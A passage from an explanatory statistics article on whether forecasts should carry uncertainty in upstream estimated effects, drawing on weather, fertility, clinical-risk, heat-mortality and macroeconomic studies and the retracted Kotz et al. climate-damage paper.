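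A cut analysis, which blocks this feedback, leaves the upstream posterior unchanged:

p_cut(θ | y, z) = ∫ p(θ | y, ζ) p(ζ | z) dζ

Resampling produces this distribution, so the distribution has the same pull towards zero when exposures have independent errors. Computing it by other means can be harder. Martyn Plummer's 2015 paper, *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, examines a common shortcut. According to Villejo and colleagues' summary of the paper, the shortcut may not converge to a well-defined distribution unless the analyst modifies it.

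Villejo and colleagues propose the Q method, which avoids repeated fits by adding an upstream error term to the second model, with a prior that reflects the upstream uncertainty. The second data set helps to estimate that error term, so in this respect the method resembles a joint analysis, although they describe it as cutting feedback. This may be why its dengue coefficients were about 10% higher than the plug-in ones, while those from resampling were lower. It did about as well as resampling in the first calibration experiment and slightly worse in some of the count models, and its speed advantage depends on the model.

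### When the first stage can be ignored

Economists call a covariate that comes from an earlier estimation a generated regressor. Adrian Pagan analysed the problem in 1984, and Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel published a general correction for the standard errors in 1985. The main condition for ignoring the first stage follows from writing the second regression in terms of the estimated covariate:

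y = γ₀ + γ₁μ̂ + γ₁(μ − μ̂) + e

The upstream error enters only after being multiplied by γ₁, so if γ₁ is zero, the error disappears and the ordinary standard errors are correct. An analyst can therefore use the ordinary standard errors to test whether the covariate has any effect. This doesn't help a forecaster much, because a covariate with no effect is not useful in a forecast.

If γ₁ is not zero, the first stage matters less the more precise it is compared with the second. In the straight-line model, with separate data for the two stages and fairly small errors, the correction is approximately

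(relative standard error of γ̂₁)² = (ordinary relative standard error)² + (relative standard error of b̂₁)²

Suppose the ordinary relative standard error is 10%, and the upstream slope has a relative standard error of 7%, the same as the temperature effect in the load example. The total is then 12.2%, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval for γ₁ covers the true value about 89% of the time. If the upstream team had ten times as much data, the total would be 10.2% and the correction would hardly matter.

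In *Instrumental and Proximal Causal Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Zhang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) measured the contribution of the first stage in a more flexible model. Their method estimates causal effects when an unobserved variable influences both the covariate and the outcome. A holiday, for example, can raise both air fares and ticket sales. One solution is to use an instrument, a variable such as fuel cost that affects sales only through the fare. The first stage estimates how the covariate depends on the instrument, and the second uses this to estimate the causal curve relating the outcome to the covariate. Their second stage is a Gaussian process, which gives a normal distribution for the curve's height at every point.

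Their standard method treats the first stage as known. To measure the uncertainty this omits, they re-estimated the first stage on resampled data, calculated the resulting variance in the causal curve, and added it to the second-stage variance. The second-stage variance was often 10 to 1,000 times as large as the first-stage variance. Including the first-stage variance also did not substantially change how well the reported uncertainty identified the least accurate estimates. They therefore left it out of their main method, which also kept the calculation simple.

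Including the first stage's uncertainty had a less consistent effect on coverage. In six of the ten settings, it raised the coverage of nominal 95% intervals by less than one percentage point. In the other four, coverage rose by between 4 and 10 points, for example from 83.9% to 93.9% for a sine-shaped curve with an instrument of medium strength. A variance ratio of 0.1 should lower coverage by only about 1.2 points, so the ratio must sometimes be higher, at least along parts of the curve. Chance may also explain some of the larger gains, since the standard errors for the two sine-curve settings with the largest gains range from 8 to 17 points.

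These intervals are for the causal curve, so they don't include outcome noise. A prediction interval for ticket sales would also include that noise, so the first stage would account for an even smaller share of its variance.

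## Real forecasts scored against outcomes

Scores against real outcomes also reflect biased inputs, wrong model forms and changes in the process, which most of the simulations excluded. To isolate the effect of parameter uncertainty, researchers need two sets of forecasts for the same outcomes that differ only in whether they treat the estimated parameters as known. Siegert and colleagues made this comparison for three sets of weather and climate forecasts.

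### Weather and climate forecasts

Weather centres run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions and call the resulting set of forecasts an ensemble. The ensemble's mean is often biased and its spread is often wrong, so meteorologists correct it using past forecasts and observations. The simplest correction is the regression described earlier, which relates the observation y to the ensemble mean m. Here m is the covariate and its coefficient b is the covariate effect. This version assumes that the noise has the same variance every day. Non-homogeneous Gaussian regression also uses the ensemble's variance v, since a wide spread may mean that the weather is harder to predict:

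y ~ N(a + bm, c + dv)

For the simple regression, the t distribution given earlier accounts for parameter uncertainty. The second version has no such formula, so Siegert and colleagues use a *predictive bootstrap*, which they credit to Harris (1989). From a record of n past forecasts and their observations, the forecaster draws n cases at random with replacement, re-estimates a, b, c and d, and calculates the normal distribution they imply for the new forecast. After many repetitions, the forecaster averages these distributions with equal weight. This is Monte Carlo propagation with re-fitted parameters in place of posterior draws. Like the t distribution, the averaged distribution is usually wider than the plug-in one and has heavier tails, but its peak can also be in a different place.

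The first data set contains a Canadian climate model's forecasts of annual mean temperature around the world. Siegert and colleagues corrected the forecasts for 1991 to 2010 with the simple regression, each time using the previous 25 years of data with linear trends removed. Plug-in 90% intervals contained 81% of the observed temperatures, and intervals from the t distribution contained 89%. The t distribution also improved both the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in most places.

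This gain is larger than theory predicts. With two coefficients and 25 observations, r averages about 0.08, and plug-in intervals should cover about 87% of outcomes, but these covered 81%. The t distribution typically makes a 90% interval about 8% wider, which would normally raise coverage from 81% to about 84%. Siegert and colleagues don't discuss the difference. Perhaps many forecasts were far from the mean of their training data, where the formula widens the interval more. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only 20 forecast years and temperatures in neighbouring places vary together. About half of the typical widening comes from uncertainty about the noise, so the gain isn't all due to accounting for uncertainty about the covariate effect.

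The second data set is much smaller, with 20 winter forecasts by the UK Met Office of the North Atlantic Oscillation, measured as the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland. The ensemble mean had a correlation of 0.62 with the outcome. The ensemble's spread had a correlation of 0.45 with the size of the error, but this drops to 0.3 when 2010 is left out, so the estimate of d depends heavily on one year. Siegert and colleagues corrected each forecast using the other 19 and averaged over 500 bootstrap re-fits, which differed considerably from one another.

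When the outcome was near the centre of the forecast, the plug-in and bootstrap forecasts had almost the same log score. The bootstrap forecast scored better in 1994, 2005 and 2010, when the outcome was far into the tail. Theory predicts this pattern, but three events are too few to show how large the gain would be over a longer period, and Siegert and colleagues say that 20 forecasts are too few for a robust analysis.

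The third data set has 8,879 daily forecasts of the temperature near New York City two days ahead, from 1990 to 2014. Siegert and colleagues re-estimated the parameters for each forecast from the most recent days and varied the length of this training window. The bootstrap improved both scores. The gain shrank as the window grew, but it was still visible when the window held hundreds of past forecasts.

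| Score | Best window, plug-in | Best window, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 400 days | 50 days |
| CRPS | 60 days | 50 days |

A short training window lets the correction adapt to the seasons and to changes in the weather model, but it makes the parameter estimates noisier. A plug-in forecaster who cares about the log score needs more than a year of data to limit that noise, even though much of the data comes from the wrong season. When the forecast accounts for the noise, 50 days works best. Propagating parameter uncertainty may therefore help partly by letting the forecaster use fewer but more relevant data.

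With a 50-day window, too many outcomes fell in the tails of the plug-in forecasts. The bootstrap over-corrected, making the forecast distributions slightly too wide. Some bias also remained, which Siegert and colleagues suggest may mean the regression itself fits poorly.

They also found that accounting for parameter uncertainty did not improve forecasts of seasonal average temperatures in Europe three months ahead, from a model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Calibration and average skill stayed the same, and scores improved in only half of the places, as expected by chance. They found no data set in which accounting for this uncertainty made the forecasts worse on average.

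### Why the log score gained more

In these comparisons, the log score improved more than the CRPS because it is more sensitive to outcomes in the tail. Suppose the load forecaster's plug-in distribution has a standard deviation of 200 MW, and allowing for an r of 0.25 raises it to 224 MW. If load is then 600 MW above the centre, the wider distribution gives this outcome 2.2 times the probability density, which improves the log score by 0.79. The CRPS, for which lower is better, improves only from 487 to 474 MW, less than 3%.

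For an outcome this far out, the CRPS is approximately the distance from the forecast's centre minus 0.56 forecast standard deviations. Widening the forecast changes only the second term, and the 600 MW distance still makes up most of the score. The main term of the log score is the squared distance divided by twice the forecast variance, so a larger variance reduces the whole term.

The training window, by contrast, affects where the forecast is centred. In the New York data, the length of the window affected the CRPS much more than parameter uncertainty did, but the two affected the log score about equally.

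### Exponential smoothing

The best-known figures on narrow intervals come from a study without a paired comparison. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2002) applied its methods to real series from two public forecasting contests, the M-competition and the M3-competition. Hyndsight gives a coverage of 71% to 87% for nominal 95% intervals, based on the journal version's tests on data held back from the fitting.

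If parameter error alone caused this shortfall, r would have to be between about 0.7 and 2.4. That is possible, since estimation error alone caused shortfalls of this size in the simulations by Snyder, Ord and Koehler.

But the framework is designed for automatic forecasting, in which software also chooses the model's form from the data. In the freerangestats.info experiment, that choice did more harm than estimating the coefficients. The processes behind the real series may also have changed. Measuring the share due to parameter error would have required a second set of intervals from the same fitted models, with only parameter uncertainty added.

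### Fertility rates

The United Nations (UN) publishes probabilistic projections of each country's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. The method it adopted in 2015 treats the UN's own estimates of past rates as exact. But only 80 of 201 countries have at least 30 years of birth registration records, and the rest rely mainly on surveys and censuses. Liu and Raftery (2020), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values in Probabilistic Projections*, tested projections that allow for errors in these estimates.

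Their method has two stages. First, they estimate the bias and error variance of each type of data source, such as a census or a particular survey programme, by comparing its figures with the UN estimates. Then they fit the fertility model, treating the true past rates as unknown. Each simulated future starts from a different plausible history, whereas in the original method all futures start from the same rate. Since projections build on the latest rate, an error in that rate carries forward.

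Liu and Raftery fitted both versions to data from before 2005 and projected fertility for 2005–10 and 2010–15 in all 201 countries. The original 95% intervals contained 80.1% of the later UN estimates, and the new ones contained 92.1%. For 80% intervals, coverage rose from 64.0% to 77.8%. The average error of the point forecasts fell by only about 3%, so most of the improvement was in the intervals. (Liu and Raftery's 2018 preprint reported a smaller gain for 95% intervals, from 86.7% to 94.5%.)

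The outcomes in this test are estimates, which the UN revises as new data arrive. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for 2005–10, measured against different UN revisions.

| UN revision | Past rates treated as known | Past rates treated as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 2010 | 89.8% | 97.4% |
| 2012 | 79.9% | 95.4% |
| 2015 | 78.6% | 92.1% |
| 2017 | 78.4% | 92.4% |

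The 2008 revision is a weak test of the original method, which looks excellent when judged by it. The period 2005–10 wasn't over in 2008, so the UN had to estimate its fertility from much the same information that the method used. The 2008 revision gave 5.32 children per woman for Nigeria in 2005–10, and the 2015 revision gave 5.91. A forecaster who checks intervals against provisional figures can easily miss this kind of error.

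Most of the remaining misses are on one side. In 2005–10, 20.9% of outcomes were above the new 80% intervals and 1.0% were below, instead of 10% on each side, so the projections were centred too low. One likely reason is that Liu and Raftery had to assume that the 2008 estimates were unbiased, and later revisions raised some of them, including Nigeria's. Wider intervals contained more of the high outcomes without correcting the projections' bias, so some of the gain in coverage may come from compensating for it.

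The study also shows how an upstream team can report too little uncertainty. For the Demographic and Health Surveys in Nigeria, Liu and Raftery's estimated errors were four to five times as large as the standard errors based on the survey design. Propagating only the design-based errors would have included 4% to 6% of the error variance they found. Liu and Raftery also leave out some uncertainty, because they plug in their first-stage estimates of bias and error variance as if they were known. Some of these estimates rest on only two or three observations per source in a country. They think a joint model would be much more complicated and unlikely to change the results appreciably.

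Propagation can also add uncertainty that isn't there. Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, describe software that includes the new method as an option, although the default still treats past rates as known. For Switzerland, which has nearly perfect records, the new method at first gave noticeably wider intervals because the estimation process introduced errors into good data. When they set the software to treat the records of Switzerland and similar countries as unbiased, the projections were almost the same as the original ones. (The new projections also used annual instead of five-year data, so this wasn't a pure test of propagation.)

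### Risk predictions for heart-attack patients

*Progression to the mean* compares plug-in and averaged predictions using data on 40,830 patients from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial of emergency treatments for heart attacks. About 7% of the patients died within 30 days. For each sample size, Sadatsafavi and Riley drew 500 small samples of patients, fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors for the risk of death to each sample, and tested the predictions on the remaining patients.

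The forecast for each patient is a single number, the risk of death, so this evidence is about probabilities rather than the width of intervals. For risks below 50%, averaging over the coefficients usually raises the forecast towards 50%, much as it raises an expected count. For one example patient, a model without shrinkage fitted to 500 cases gave a plug-in risk of 3.2% and an averaged risk of 3.6%. Other ways of fitting the model gave risks of up to 5.0%, so the fitting method could matter more than averaging did for this patient.

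The main measure is net benefit, which scores a policy of treating every patient whose predicted risk is above some threshold. Each treated patient who would otherwise die counts as a gain, and each unnecessary treatment counts as a loss, with a weight that depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 2%, one gain offsets 49 unnecessary treatments. Sadatsafavi and Riley then subtract the net benefit of treating everyone or of treating no one, whichever is higher.

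They also estimated how many patients a plug-in model would need to match the averaged predictions. The table gives these numbers for a flat prior, which leaves the coefficients as estimated, and for the Jeffreys prior, which shrinks them slightly.

| Sample size | Prior | 2% threshold | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Flat | 520 | 369 | 273 |
| 250 | Jeffreys | 327 | 279 | 266 |
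| 1,000 | Flat | 1,392 | 1,216 | 1,067 |
| 1,000 | Jeffreys | 1,132 | 1,113 | 1,134 |

With 250 patients, a flat prior and a 2% threshold, the plug-in model has a net benefit of −0.019, which is worse than treating everyone. Averaging raises it to 0.022. With the Jeffreys prior, the plug-in model has a net benefit of 0.014, and averaging raises it to 0.021. Averaging and shrinking the coefficients therefore partly substitute for each other. With 1,000 patients, the gains in net benefit are all 0.003 or less.

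Averaging didn't improve every measure. With a flat prior and small samples, it increased the mean squared error of the predictions. In separate simulations with invented patients, it increased net benefit at low thresholds but slightly reduced it at the highest one, for all four priors and every sample size. With 2.5 deaths or other events per predictor and the Jeffreys prior, averaging was equivalent to having 3.9 events per predictor at the low threshold, but only 2.2 at the high threshold. This may be because averaging made the predicted risks too high overall, so more patients who didn't need treatment crossed the high threshold.

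### Testing an upstream effect by itself

Few studies of real forecasts isolate whether a two-stage forecaster should propagate V when the covariate effect comes from a separate study. Siegert and colleagues estimate the effect and the noise from the same record and correct for uncertainty about both. In Liu and Raftery's projections, the main uncertain inputs are past values of the outcome. The clinical comparison changes only the handling of the coefficients, but its outcome is a yes-or-no event, and its development and test patients come from the same trial.

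A direct test would take β̂ and V from an upstream study, hold σ and the covariate values fixed, and issue forecasts with and without V. Many years of forecasts from one β̂ wouldn't be enough, because the plug-in intervals would look well calibrated if that estimate happened to be close to the true β.

An electricity company with a long record could avoid this problem by using the design of the clinical study. It could repeatedly estimate the temperature effect from a small, randomly chosen part of the record, then forecast the remaining days with and without V. Each repetition would have a different upstream error, so the average coverage would show how much ignoring V reduces coverage. The company could also add up the forecasts over 30 days, where the loss should in theory be much larger than for single days.

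## Projections that divide variance by source

Long-range projections rarely have outcomes to score, but many carry effect uncertainty through by Monte Carlo simulation, and some report how much of the total variance it causes. That share converts directly into the variance ratio:

r = share / (1 − share)

If effect uncertainty causes 10% of the variance, r is 0.11, and a nominal 95% plug-in interval would cover 93.7% of outcomes. If it causes half, r is 1 and coverage falls to 83%. These figures assume the projection measures the other sources of variance correctly, which is often doubtful.

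### Dividing the variance

The usual method varies one source at a time. The analyst runs the simulation with draws of the covariate effect, holding everything else at its best estimate, and records the variance of the results. After repeating this for every other source, the analyst divides each variance by the total.

Varying one source at a time works when the sources add, but a covariate and its effect multiply. Suppose the load company has a much less precise upstream study, with a standard error of 25 MW per degree, and a temperature forecast of 8 degrees above reference with a standard error of 3 degrees. Varying the effect alone gives a variance of 40,000, varying the temperature alone gives 22,500, and the outcome noise adds another 40,000. These sum to 102,500, but varying everything together gives 108,125. The remaining 5,625 is an interaction: an error in the effect causes a larger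 forecast error on days that are hotter than forecast.

An analyst could instead add the sources one at a time and record how much each raises the variance, but the shares then depend on the order. The effect's share is 37% if the analyst adds it before the temperature and 42% if the analyst adds it after. A plug-in forecaster fixes the effect and lets everything else vary, so 42% is the right measure of what a plug-in forecast leaves out. It corresponds to an r of 0.73.

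Statisticians call this larger figure the total-effect index. *Projected heat-related mortality under climate change in the metropolitan area of Skopje* reports such indexes for several sources, including sampling error in the estimated effect of heat. Total-effect indexes count each interaction more than once, so they can add up to more than 100%. *Projections of heatwave-attributable mortality under climate change and future population scenarios*, a study of China, avoids this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. In the load example, averaging gives the effect a share of 40%, which slightly understates the loss from plugging in the estimated effect.

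In the load example, the interaction is s²/μ² times as large as the effect's separate contribution, where μ is the expected covariate value and s its standard error. The interaction therefore matters most when the covariate is close to its reference level. If the company expected a day exactly at the reference temperature, varying the effect alone would give no variance, although the effect's true share would be 8%. Lanser and Kranendonk (2008), in *Investigating uncertainty in macroeconomic forecasts by stochastic simulation*, give an extreme example in which two uncertain quantities both have an expected value of zero. Varying either one alone then gives no variance in their product, whatever its actual variance.

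If an analyst leaves out a source of uncertainty, it gets no share of the variance, and the remaining shares still add up to 100%. *Aging Will Amplify the Heat-related Mortality Risk under a Changing Climate*, a projection for Beijing, divides its variance among emission scenarios, climate models, population scenarios and assumptions about adaptation. It leaves out uncertainty in the estimated effect of heat, so the results can't show whether that uncertainty matters.

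### Heat and mortality

Projections of heat deaths are a clear case of two-stage forecasting with a directly used effect. Vicedo-Cabrera, Sera and Gasparrini (2019), in *A hands-on tutorial on a modelling framework for projections of climate change*, explain the method with data from London. The upstream model relates daily deaths from 1990 to 2012 to daily temperature, allowing for effects that last up to 21 days. It produces an exposure-response curve, which gives the relative risk (RR) of death at each temperature compared with the temperature at which mortality is lowest. The analyst then applies the curve to future temperatures from climate models:

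heat deaths = total deaths × (RR − 1) / RR

If 100 people die on a day when the relative risk is 1.25, the formula attributes 20 of the deaths to heat. It would attribute 9 at a relative risk of 1.1 and 29 at 1.4.

The hottest future days lie beyond the observed temperatures, so the analyst has to extend the temperature-mortality curve, usually as a straight line on the log scale. Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues identify this extrapolation as an important source of uncertainty. They project that heat-related mortality in London will rise by 4.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.8%.

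An updated tutorial by Quijal-Zamorano, Masselot and colleagues (2026), *Projecting climate change impacts on health*, shows how to include the curve's uncertainty in the projections. The analyst draws sets of coefficients from a joint normal distribution, which keeps the correlations recorded in V, and calculates a curve from each set. The analyst then combines every curve with every climate model. The point estimate averages the best-fitting curve's results over the climate models, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results from the sampled curves. The tutorial uses 100 draws and three climate models to keep its example small, and notes that applied studies use 500 to 1,000 draws. The interval leaves out uncertainty in the population forecasts because each scenario comes with only one forecast.

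Applied projections follow this pattern. *Projecting heat-related excess mortality under climate change scenarios in China* combines 1,000 sets of coefficients with 28 climate models. For American cities, *Increasing mitigation ambition to meet the Paris Agreement's temperature goal* combines 101 curves, including the best estimate, with 90 climate simulations.

Masselot, Mistry and colleagues (2025) made projections for 854 European cities in *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change*. For each city and age group, they combined 500 curves with 19 climate models, giving 9,500 results. In a scenario with little effort to cut emissions and no adaptation to heat, climate change causes a net 2.3 million extra deaths between 2015 and 2099 (95% interval 0.3 to 4.8 million). By the end of the century, the net effect is 45.4 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people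 (interval 0.7 to 106.0).

These intervals combine uncertainty from the curves and the climate models, and Masselot and colleagues don't give a version with the curves held fixed. But they also report results for the years in which each climate model reaches a given level of global warming, which removes most of the disagreement about how fast the planet warms. At 4 °C, the net effect is 41.7 deaths per 100,000, close to the end-of-century figure, with an interval from 9.6 to 81.4. That interval is about two thirds as wide as the end-of-century one, which implies a little under half the variance. The remaining variance comes from the curves and from other differences between climate models, so the curves probably account for no more than about half of the end-of-century variance, which would put r at 0.9 or less. The comparison is rough because the two results cover different years and perhaps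 different sets of models.

The same data show why analysts should calculate the interval for a combined result from the joint draws. The net effect is the sum of an increase in heat deaths and a decrease in cold deaths, but its interval is narrower than the one for heat deaths alone (105 deaths per 100,000 wide, compared with 129). Projections from a climate model with more warming have more heat deaths and fewer cold deaths, so the two errors partly cancel.

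In a smaller study, *Variability in Temperature-Related Mortality Projections under Climate Change*, Benmarhnia, Sottile and colleagues (2014) projected heat deaths in Montreal for the summers of 2020 to 2037, using 32 climate simulations. They attributed 38% of the variability in deaths to the estimated relative risks (the curve), more than to any other source. This would make r about 0.6.

But they used three sets of risks instead of random draws: the best estimate and the two that produced the ends of a 95% interval. Giving the two extremes the same weight as the best estimate exaggerates the variance. For a normal distribution, three equally weighted points at the centre and 1.96 standard errors either side have 2.6 times the variance of random draws. Correcting for this reduces the share to about 19% and r to about 0.24, so plug-in coverage would be 92% instead of 88%.

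Even the corrected figure applies only to the *expected* number of heat deaths. In the historical data, about 3,400 people died in Montreal in an average summer. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, chance alone gives that number a standard deviation of 58, which is large compared with the projected 34 to 174 heat deaths per summer. A forecast of recorded deaths would have to include this noise, which would reduce the curve's share of the variance, though that share would rise again for a total over many summers.

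The draws also assume that the curve will stay the same. Masselot and colleagues tested this assumption separately. When they halved the excess risk from heat, the end-of-century net effect fell from 45.4 to 17.8 deaths per 100,000. V contains no information about whether people will adapt, so drawing more curves wouldn't add this uncertainty to the interval.

### Why the shares differ

In some projections, uncertainty in the estimated effect accounts for most of the variance. In *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature*, Waidelich, Batibeniz and colleagues (2024) combined 1,000 draws of the coefficients with 199 climate simulations from 33 models to project how warming would change gross domestic product (GDP). At 3 °C of warming, the average projected loss was 10.0% of global GDP, and the middle 80% of results ran from 5.1% to 14.9%.

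The projections divide the variance into three parts. The part from year-to-year weather is the variance within each climate model, with the coefficients held at their best estimates. The part from disagreement between climate models is the variance of the models' average results. The part from coefficient uncertainty is the variance that remains between draws of the coefficients after averaging over all models and years. This division leaves out interactions between the sources, but a check with another method led to the same conclusions.

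Coefficient uncertainty is the main source of variance in projected damage from higher average temperatures, especially at high levels of warming. This is consistent with the variance ratio r, because x∗ is the amount of warming and x∗′Vx∗ grows with its square. For damage from changes in rainfall and temperature variability, the main source is year-to-year weather. These long-term changes are probably small compared with ordinary swings, which makes r small even if the coefficients are poorly known. Fixing the level of warming also raises the coefficients' share of the variance, because in a projection for a fixed year, uncertainty about how much the planet will have warmed would add to the denominator of r.

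In macroeconomic forecasts, that denominator is often large. Lanser and Kranendonk studied the main model of the CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau. The model has about 300 parameters. They simulated four sources of error: provisional data, parameters, the residuals of the equations, and variables that the bureau forecasts outside the model, such as world trade and international prices. Each experiment had 2,000 runs. The table gives shares of the variance four years ahead, and the r and plug-in coverage those shares imply.

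| Forecast | Outside variables | Parameters | r | Coverage of nominal 95% plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export volume | 92% | 5% | 0.05 | 94.4% |
| GDP | 83% | 10% | 0.11 | 93.7% |
| Consumption | 66% | 24% | 0.32 | 91.2% |
| Wages | 35% | 34% | 0.52 | 88.9% |
| Investment | 44% | 35% | 0.54 | 88.6% |

Parameter error matters little for exports and GDP because world trade and foreign prices are so hard to predict. It matters more for wages because they depend less on world trade and foreign prices, and because errors in the model's wage equation accumulate. After four years, the standard deviation of the parameter error is 3.7 percentage points for wages, compared with 0.9 for GDP.

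Lanser and Kranendonk added up variances from separate runs. They also varied the parameters and outside variables together and found only minor differences, so the interaction between the two is small here. The starting point matters more, because starting the simulated errors in 2014 instead of 2011 increased the parameters' contribution to the variance of GDP after four years by about 45%.

Plugging in parameter estimates can be unsafe for some uses of a model even when the parameters account for a small share of the variance. Suppose a minister asks what GDP would be in four years if world trade and prices followed a given path. The variance from trade and prices drops out, leaving a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points from the parameters and 0.75 from the provisional data and residuals combined. This raises r from 0.11 to about 1.35, so a plug-in interval would cover about 80%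 of outcomes instead of 94%.

A long upstream record also reduces r, by making the parameter estimates more precise. For a river-flow model with eight parameters, calibrated on ten years of daily flows, average r would be 8/3,650, or 0.002, if every day counted as an independent observation. River flow is persistent, so perhaps only one day in 20 provides new information. Even then, r would be 0.04 and plug-in coverage 94.5%. Most of the forecast variance would come from future rainfall and the model's day-to-day errors. This average would not apply to a flood far larger than any in the record.

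A source that contributes only a small share of the variance can also matter for a decision. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* summarises work by Michael Clements and David Hendry, who found that shifts in the structure of the economy and errors in a model's form cause the most persistent forecast errors. The paper nevertheless analyses only parameter uncertainty, partly because nobody can specify in advance which shifts might occur.

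Parameter uncertainty also has a special role in policy, which the economist William Brainard analysed in 1967. Suppose a central bank wants to change inflation by an amount g, and moving its interest rate by x changes inflation by βx. If the bank wants to minimise the expected squared miss, the quantity to minimise is

(β̂x − g)² + x²V + σ²

The best choice is x = β̂g / (β̂² + V), which is smaller than the plug-in choice, g/β̂. The noise variance σ² doesn't affect the decision because the bank can't change it. But a larger move increases the damage from an error in the estimated effect. If the standard error is half the size of the effect, the best move is 20% smaller than the plug-in one, however small r is. This assumes the error in the estimated effect is uncorrelated with the noise. Brainard showed that other correlations can justify a larger move.

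### Simulated and actual errors

These shares divide a model's simulated variance, which can differ greatly from the variance of actual forecast errors. The Dutch bureau publishes regular forecasts, so Lanser and Kranendonk could compare the two. For medium-term GDP, the simulated standard error was 0.8 percentage points, while the root mean squared error of past forecasts was 1.3. Actual errors therefore had about 2.6 times the simulated variance. If the simulation measured the parameters' contribution correctly, that contribution was about 4% of the actual variance, compared with 10% of the simulated variance.

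The largest gap was for export prices one year ahead, where the simulated error was 1.6 points and the actual error was 6.4. Lanser and Kranendonk attribute this gap to changes in how much energy the economy uses, since their simulations assumed present conditions. The simulations also left out uncertainty about government policy. For wages one year ahead, the simulated error was larger than the actual one, probably because the bureau's forecasters add information about wage agreements that employers and unions have already signed.

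The choice of historical period also affects the total variance, which is the denominator of each source's share. A 1994 study at the same bureau, with a simpler model, put the standard error for output four years ahead at 5.7 points, twice the 2008 figure. Lanser and Kranendonk attribute the larger error mainly to the volatile world prices of the 1970s and early 1980s. The parameter error they found in 2008 would have made up about 2% of the total variance in the 1994 study.

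Nobody can make this comparison yet for deaths or damage at the end of the century. Nobody will ever be able to make it for Masselot and colleagues' main result, which is the difference between deaths with climate change and deaths in the same population without it, because only one of the two can be observed. Researchers could, however, test the curves on deaths that cities have recorded. For example, they could estimate a curve from data up to 2005 and use it to forecast total deaths in later hot summers from the observed temperatures, with and without V. This test would not show how people will adapt over the next 70 years, but it would show whether V is about the right size.

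### When the upstream covariance is wrong

Carrying V through the forecast helps only if V is right. A prominent failure began with *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* in April 2024. They estimated how past weather had affected economic growth and used the estimates to project the cost of future warming. They did carry the uncertainty in those estimates into the projections, by re-estimating the model on resampled data.

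Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, examines a study that divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, to get more data than earlier studies had. Schötz argues that these regions provide much less new information than the same number of independent regions would. When growth in one region was higher than the model predicted, it was usually higher in the country's other regions too. These prediction errors had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, but only 0.03 between consecutive years in the same region.

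These correlations enter the covariance matrix of the estimates through

V = (X′X)⁻¹ X′ΣX (X′X)⁻¹

where X contains the past covariate values and Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. Analysts can't estimate every entry of Σ, so they usually sort the observations into clusters and assume that errors in different clusters are uncorrelated. Kotz and colleagues made each region a cluster. This allowed for correlation over time, which was negligible, and ruled out correlation between regions, which was strong. Their resampling made the same assumption.

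Suppose 20 regions of a country have the same weather and their errors have a correlation of 0.65. The true variance of the estimated effect is then about 13 times (1 + 19 × 0.65) the variance calculated under independence, and the 20 regions provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones. This is close to a worst case, because the factor is smaller when weather differs within the country.

Schötz repeated the projection with resampling that kept the correlated regions together. The damage under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049 in the original analysis, but not before 2100 in the corrected one. The mistake had also affected the choice of model. Kotz and colleagues included weather effects lasting up to ten years, but when Schötz allowed for the correlation, cross-validation favoured much smaller models, often with no climate variables.

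Grouping all observations from the same year into one cluster also allows for correlation between countries, but it leaves few clusters, so the estimate of V is less reliable. In Schötz's simulations, unnecessary clustering made the estimate noisier but did not bias it.

A second critique concerned faulty data for Uzbekistan. The authors revised their analysis in August 2025 in response to both critiques. In December, PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that they had retracted the paper and would submit a new version. In a statement for the authors, PIK (2025) said that they "broadly agree with the issues raised" and that the changes were too large for a correction. They maintain that climate change does substantial economic damage and that the damage outweighs the cost of ambitious measures to limit it.

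According to an explanation of the retraction quoted by the political blog Legal Insurrection (2025), the range for damage by mid-century widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, and the probability that damage would differ between emission scenarios by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%. The new range is 1.4 times as wide, so the original analysis had included only about half the variance. Correlation between regions accounts for only part of the difference, because the authors also corrected the Uzbek data and added control variables.

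By then, many central banks were already relying on the study, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025). The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that a network of central banks and financial supervisors had just used it to update its climate scenarios. Anyone who correctly propagated the published coefficients and their covariance matrix would still have produced intervals that were too narrow.

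In the load example, propagation improves coverage little when the reported V is too small. Suppose the upstream team estimated the temperature effect from 20 districts with the same weather, ignored a correlation of 0.65 between their errors, and reported a standard error of 3.5 MW per degree. The correct standard error would be 12.8, which would make r on a day at 8 degrees 0.26 instead of 0.02. A plug-in 95% interval would cover 91.9% of loads, and propagating the reported V would raise this only to 92.2%. For a 30-day total with independent noise, the propagated interval would have only 59% coverage.

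More draws would not help, because they would all come from the same distribution. A forecaster also cannot detect the problem from β̂ and V alone. Waidelich and colleagues took their coefficients from an earlier paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, but used standard errors clustered by country, which allow for correlation between regions of the same country. To make that choice, a forecaster needs to know which observations the upstream team treated as independent, and preferably needs the residuals to check that assumption.

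## Steps, cost and substitutes for Monte Carlo propagation

Many forecasting programs treat estimated effects as known unless the user changes a setting, so a forecaster needs to know which sources of uncertainty a program's intervals already include before adding more.

### What programs do by default

Ordinary regression software usually includes coefficient uncertainty in its prediction intervals, but time-series software usually doesn't because, as freerangestats.info explains, most time-series methods have no simple formula for it. R's standard function for ARIMA forecasts leaves it out, and the R 4.6.0 documentation lists no option to add it.

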